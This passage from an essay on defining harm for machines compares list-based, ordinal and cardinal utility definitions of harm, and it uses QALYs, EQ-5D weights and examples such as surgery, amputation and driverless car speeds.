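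The event in step 1 may be a combination, such as "death, blindness or the loss of a limb". A designer who forbids a machine to cause anything on a list has therefore given the machine a utility function that assigns 0 to outcomes that include a listed event and 1 to all others.

This need not be a welfare function, because the construction works even if the event is a full disk or a broken vase. Bellot and colleagues, who also define harm with a two-valued utility, suggest that the utility might record the state of sensitive environmental variables. Even a list of things that are usually bad for people can be wrong about what is bad for a particular person, as when it includes death and the person is in agony and wants to die. Because the numbers don't depend on the person, designers can fix them in advance, as legislators do when they write a list into a statute. The machine needs a causal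 model that covers the listed events, but not a model of what people want.

When utility has only two levels, as with survival and death, ordinal utility is enough even to compare averages. Expected harm in the formula of Richens and colleagues is then the probability that a listed event follows the act but would not have followed the default. A designer can therefore calculate risks without deciding how bad each event is, but only by treating all listed events as equally bad and everything else as harmless.

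### What each definition needs

With more than two outcomes, some definitions still need only a ranking, while others need to know how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose an operation for lameness cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, and everyone who goes without it stays lame. Two patients both rank being well above being lame, and being lame above being dead, but they have different utilities:

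| | Well | Lame | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

For both, the operation has a 20% chance of leaving the patient worse off, since this depends only on death being worse than lameness. H1, H2 and H3 use only the order of the utilities, so their verdicts are also the same for both. If being lame is the default and the patient dies, the operation did harm, because the outcome is worse than the default and the operation caused it rather than a better outcome.

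But the default has to keep its place in the order. If someone set it at 0.5 for both patients, lameness would be above the default for Ann and below it for Ben. If the operation would have cured them both, a doctor who withheld it would then harm Ben but not Ann.

Expected harm depends on the distances. With no operation as the default, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives:

- for Ann, a harm of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and a benefit of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08;
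- for Ben, a harm of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a benefit of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The operation is a bad choice for Ann and a very good one for Ben, but someone who knew only how they rank the outcomes couldn't tell the two cases apart. The tuberculosis example showed that a ranking isn't enough for interventionist harm either. The choice of zero and unit for the utilities doesn't matter. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 100 and add 7, his harm becomes 4 and his benefit 64, and the benefit is still 16 times the harm.

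The distances between utilities also matter in an example from *Quantifying Harm* about the speed of driverless cars. A trip at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk. Arriving quickly has a utility of 1, arriving later 0.9, and dying −1,000,000. If the default is 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the slower car does less harm. In the example, most people still want the faster car, and Beckers and colleagues explain this by supposing that people treat very small risks as zero. But if death had a utility of −100,000, the expected harm at the limit would be only about 0.05, and the faster car would do less harm without any adjustment to the probabilities. The two speeds do equal harm when death has a utility of about −200,000. All these utilities rank the outcomes in the same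 order, so an engineer can't use the ranking alone to decide how fast the car should go.

Adding up harm to different people requires comparable units as well. Suppose one policy lowers Ann's utility by 0.5 and another lowers Ben's by 0.4. If we double all of Ben's utilities, they still represent his preferences about every gamble, but his loss is now 0.8 and the policy that harms him counts as more harmful. Averaging harm over many patients has the same problem. Researchers who use a recorded outcome as everyone's utility avoid it by assuming that the outcome matters equally to every patient.

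Even with comparable units, no total may fit what people think. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a puzzle by Norcross about three events: one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people each running a one in a million risk of death. According to Norcross, people judge the death worse than the headaches, the headaches worse than the risks, and the risks worse than the death. Let D be the harm of a death and h the harm of a headache. The risks add up to an expected harm of 5D, so the first two judgements require

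D > 5,000,000h > 5D,

which is impossible if death is a harm. Beckers and colleagues reply that the judgements are about different risks. People compare the headaches with the risk of driving out to buy medication, which they treat as almost zero, and the single death with the risk from a poisonous gas, which they exaggerate. This removes the contradiction, but total harm then depends on how people feel about a risk as well as on what they stand to lose.

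The requirements can be set out as follows.

| Question | What it needs | Changes to the utilities that don't affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the act cause a listed event? | A list | Any that keep the two levels in order |
| Did the act harm this person, by H1 to H3? | A ranking that includes the default | Any that keep the order |
| How likely is the act to leave this person worse off? | A ranking | Any that keep the order |
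| Which act has the greater expected harm, and does its benefit outweigh it? | Cardinal utility | Moving the zero or changing the unit |
| Which policy does more harm in total? | Cardinal utility, in units comparable between people | Moving anyone's zero, or changing everyone's unit by the same factor |

A designer who can only rank outcomes can still penalise a high harm rate, as Li and colleagues do, but cannot penalise a large average loss.

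### Survival and quality-adjusted life years

Medical researchers seldom know each patient's welfare function, so they use substitutes. The simplest is survival, which hospitals record anyway. Sawant and Stensrud point out that reducing outcomes to survival and death implicitly imposes a utility function. In their tuberculosis example, that function would give a full cure and a drug-resistant infection the same value.

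A more informative substitute is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year of life by a weight for the person's health. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0, so two years at 0.5 count as much as one year in full health. In Britain, the weights usually come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels of severity for each, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health.

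Researchers usually find the weights by a method called time trade-off. They might ask someone to imagine living for ten years in a certain state, and then look for the number of years in full health that would be just as good. If the answer is seven, the weight w satisfies

10 × w = 7 × 1,

so w = 0.7. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), researchers interviewed 1,200 people about 102 of the states and used a statistical model to produce the full set of weights.

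Some health states have negative weights because people consider them worse than being dead. *Valuing health-related quality of life* describes an earlier set of weights for England in which 5.1% of the states had negative weights, compared with more than a third in the set for the older version of the questionnaire. Under either set, a machine that always ranked survival above death would sometimes be wrong, but how often depends heavily on which set we use.

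QALYs provide enough information for every question in the table, at least where health is all that matters. The weights are cardinal, so one can calculate expected harm. They are also comparable between people by convention, since a year in full health counts as 1 for everyone. This convention is a decision to count people's healthy years equally, and doesn't show that those years are equally good for the people who live them. An engineer could store the 3,125 weights in a machine that had no model of its patients' wishes. But QALYs leave out much of welfare. The theft of half a lottery prize doesn't reduce the winner's QALYs unless it affects the winner's health.

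The weights record the preferences of the general public, not of patients. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, requires the studies it relies on to use the public's preferences. The public pays for the health service, so its preferences are a reasonable basis for deciding what to fund, but they are a weaker basis for deciding whether an operation harmed a particular woman. She may know far better than the people interviewed what it is like to live with her condition.

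An average can also be wrong for almost everyone. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used an online survey to build a separate set of weights for each of 874 people. Respondents rated the levels of severity, weighted the five kinds of problem against one another, and compared poor states of health with being dead. In an illustrative example, being unable to walk lowers the weight a respondent gives to a state of health by 0.39 and extreme pain lowers it by 0.31, so a year of being unable to walk is worth 0.61 QALYs and a year in extreme pain is worth 0.69.

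Suppose a second person has these two figures the other way round, and an operation would end both people's extreme pain but leave them unable to walk. The first person would lose 0.08 QALYs a year and the second would gain 0.08. If we use the average of their weights, both states are worth 0.65, so the operation seems to neither harm nor benefit either person.

Schneider and colleagues found that preferences varied greatly between people, and that characteristics such as age, sex and income explained only a small part of the variation. Separate weights for men and women, or for the young and the old, would therefore do little to correct the errors. Some of the variation may be noise. The personal weights correctly predicted 78% of respondents' choices between further pairs of health states, while guessing would get half right. This accuracy suggests that many of the differences are real,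 but it is too low for a machine to rely on one short survey when a choice is close.

The weights also change over time. NICE thinks that what people value about their health has probably changed since researchers collected the preferences behind the older set in the 1990s. Rowen and colleagues report that anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities have more influence in the new UK set. An analysis cited by NICE examined medicines that don't extend life and found that the new set raised their cost per QALY gained by an average of 59%. If a medicine's price stays the same, that increase means its measured benefit has fallen by about 37%, though its effects are the same. NICE published a statement on implementing the new set in August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), a notice from the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association.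 A machine that measured harm in QALYs would have changed some of its verdicts with that update.

### Where fixed lists fail

A list of outcomes can leave out a harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while saving her from drowning. Their first model has only two outcomes, "drowned" and "saved". In that model, the rescue can't count as harming Betty under any default, because nothing represents the broken arm. To find that Veronica harmed her, we need a separate outcome for a rescue without the injury. Halpern and Hitchcock make the same point about causes. If a model of a forest fire has no variable for unattended campfires, nobody can use it to conclude that a campfire started the fire.

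Omissions from a list of harms matter more when a machine searches through many plans. If it looks for the fastest plan that causes no listed harm, it will choose one that does unlisted damage whenever that plan is the fastest, even by a minute. Its designers can add harms as they discover them, but usually only after someone has suffered them. A catch-all entry such as "or any other serious harm" would require the machine to recognise harms for itself, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

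A list is also of little use when every option leads to something on it. Suppose a list contains death and the loss of a limb, and a surgeon amputates a gangrenous leg to save the patient's life. If we take away the operation but hold fixed that the patient didn't die, nothing on the list happens, so the amputation caused a listed outcome. H3 doesn't rule out harm, because death also has a utility of 0 and so is no worse than losing the leg. Under the two-level function, the amputation strictly harmed the patient, and letting the patient die would have been a strict harm of the same size.

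Ranking the list solves this case. If losing a leg ranks between full health and death, H3 fails for the amputation, and only letting the patient die would be a strict harm. But a ranking isn't enough once there is risk. Suppose an antibiotic would save both leg and life in 95% of cases, and the patient would die in the other 5%. With full health at 1 and death at 0, the antibiotic has an average utility of 0.95. It is better than amputation if the patient values life without the leg at 0.9, but worse if the patient values it at 0.97. A designer could avoid these numbers by giving the prevention of death absolute priority over saving limbs, but the machine would then amputate to avoid a one in a million risk of death. And if the choice were between one patient's life and several other patients' legs, the designer would need units comparable between people, or a moral rule that doesn't depend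 on adding up harm.

The same entry can also be a grave harm to one person and no harm to another. Infertility is a terrible loss for a woman who wants children but not for one who has asked to be sterilised. An exception for consent would cover that case, but not that of an unconscious patient whose surgeon must choose between an operation that risks her speech and one that risks her sight. Both losses are on the list, and the public's weights reflect what other people would prefer. To do better, the machine would have to infer what she values from her past choices and what her family says.
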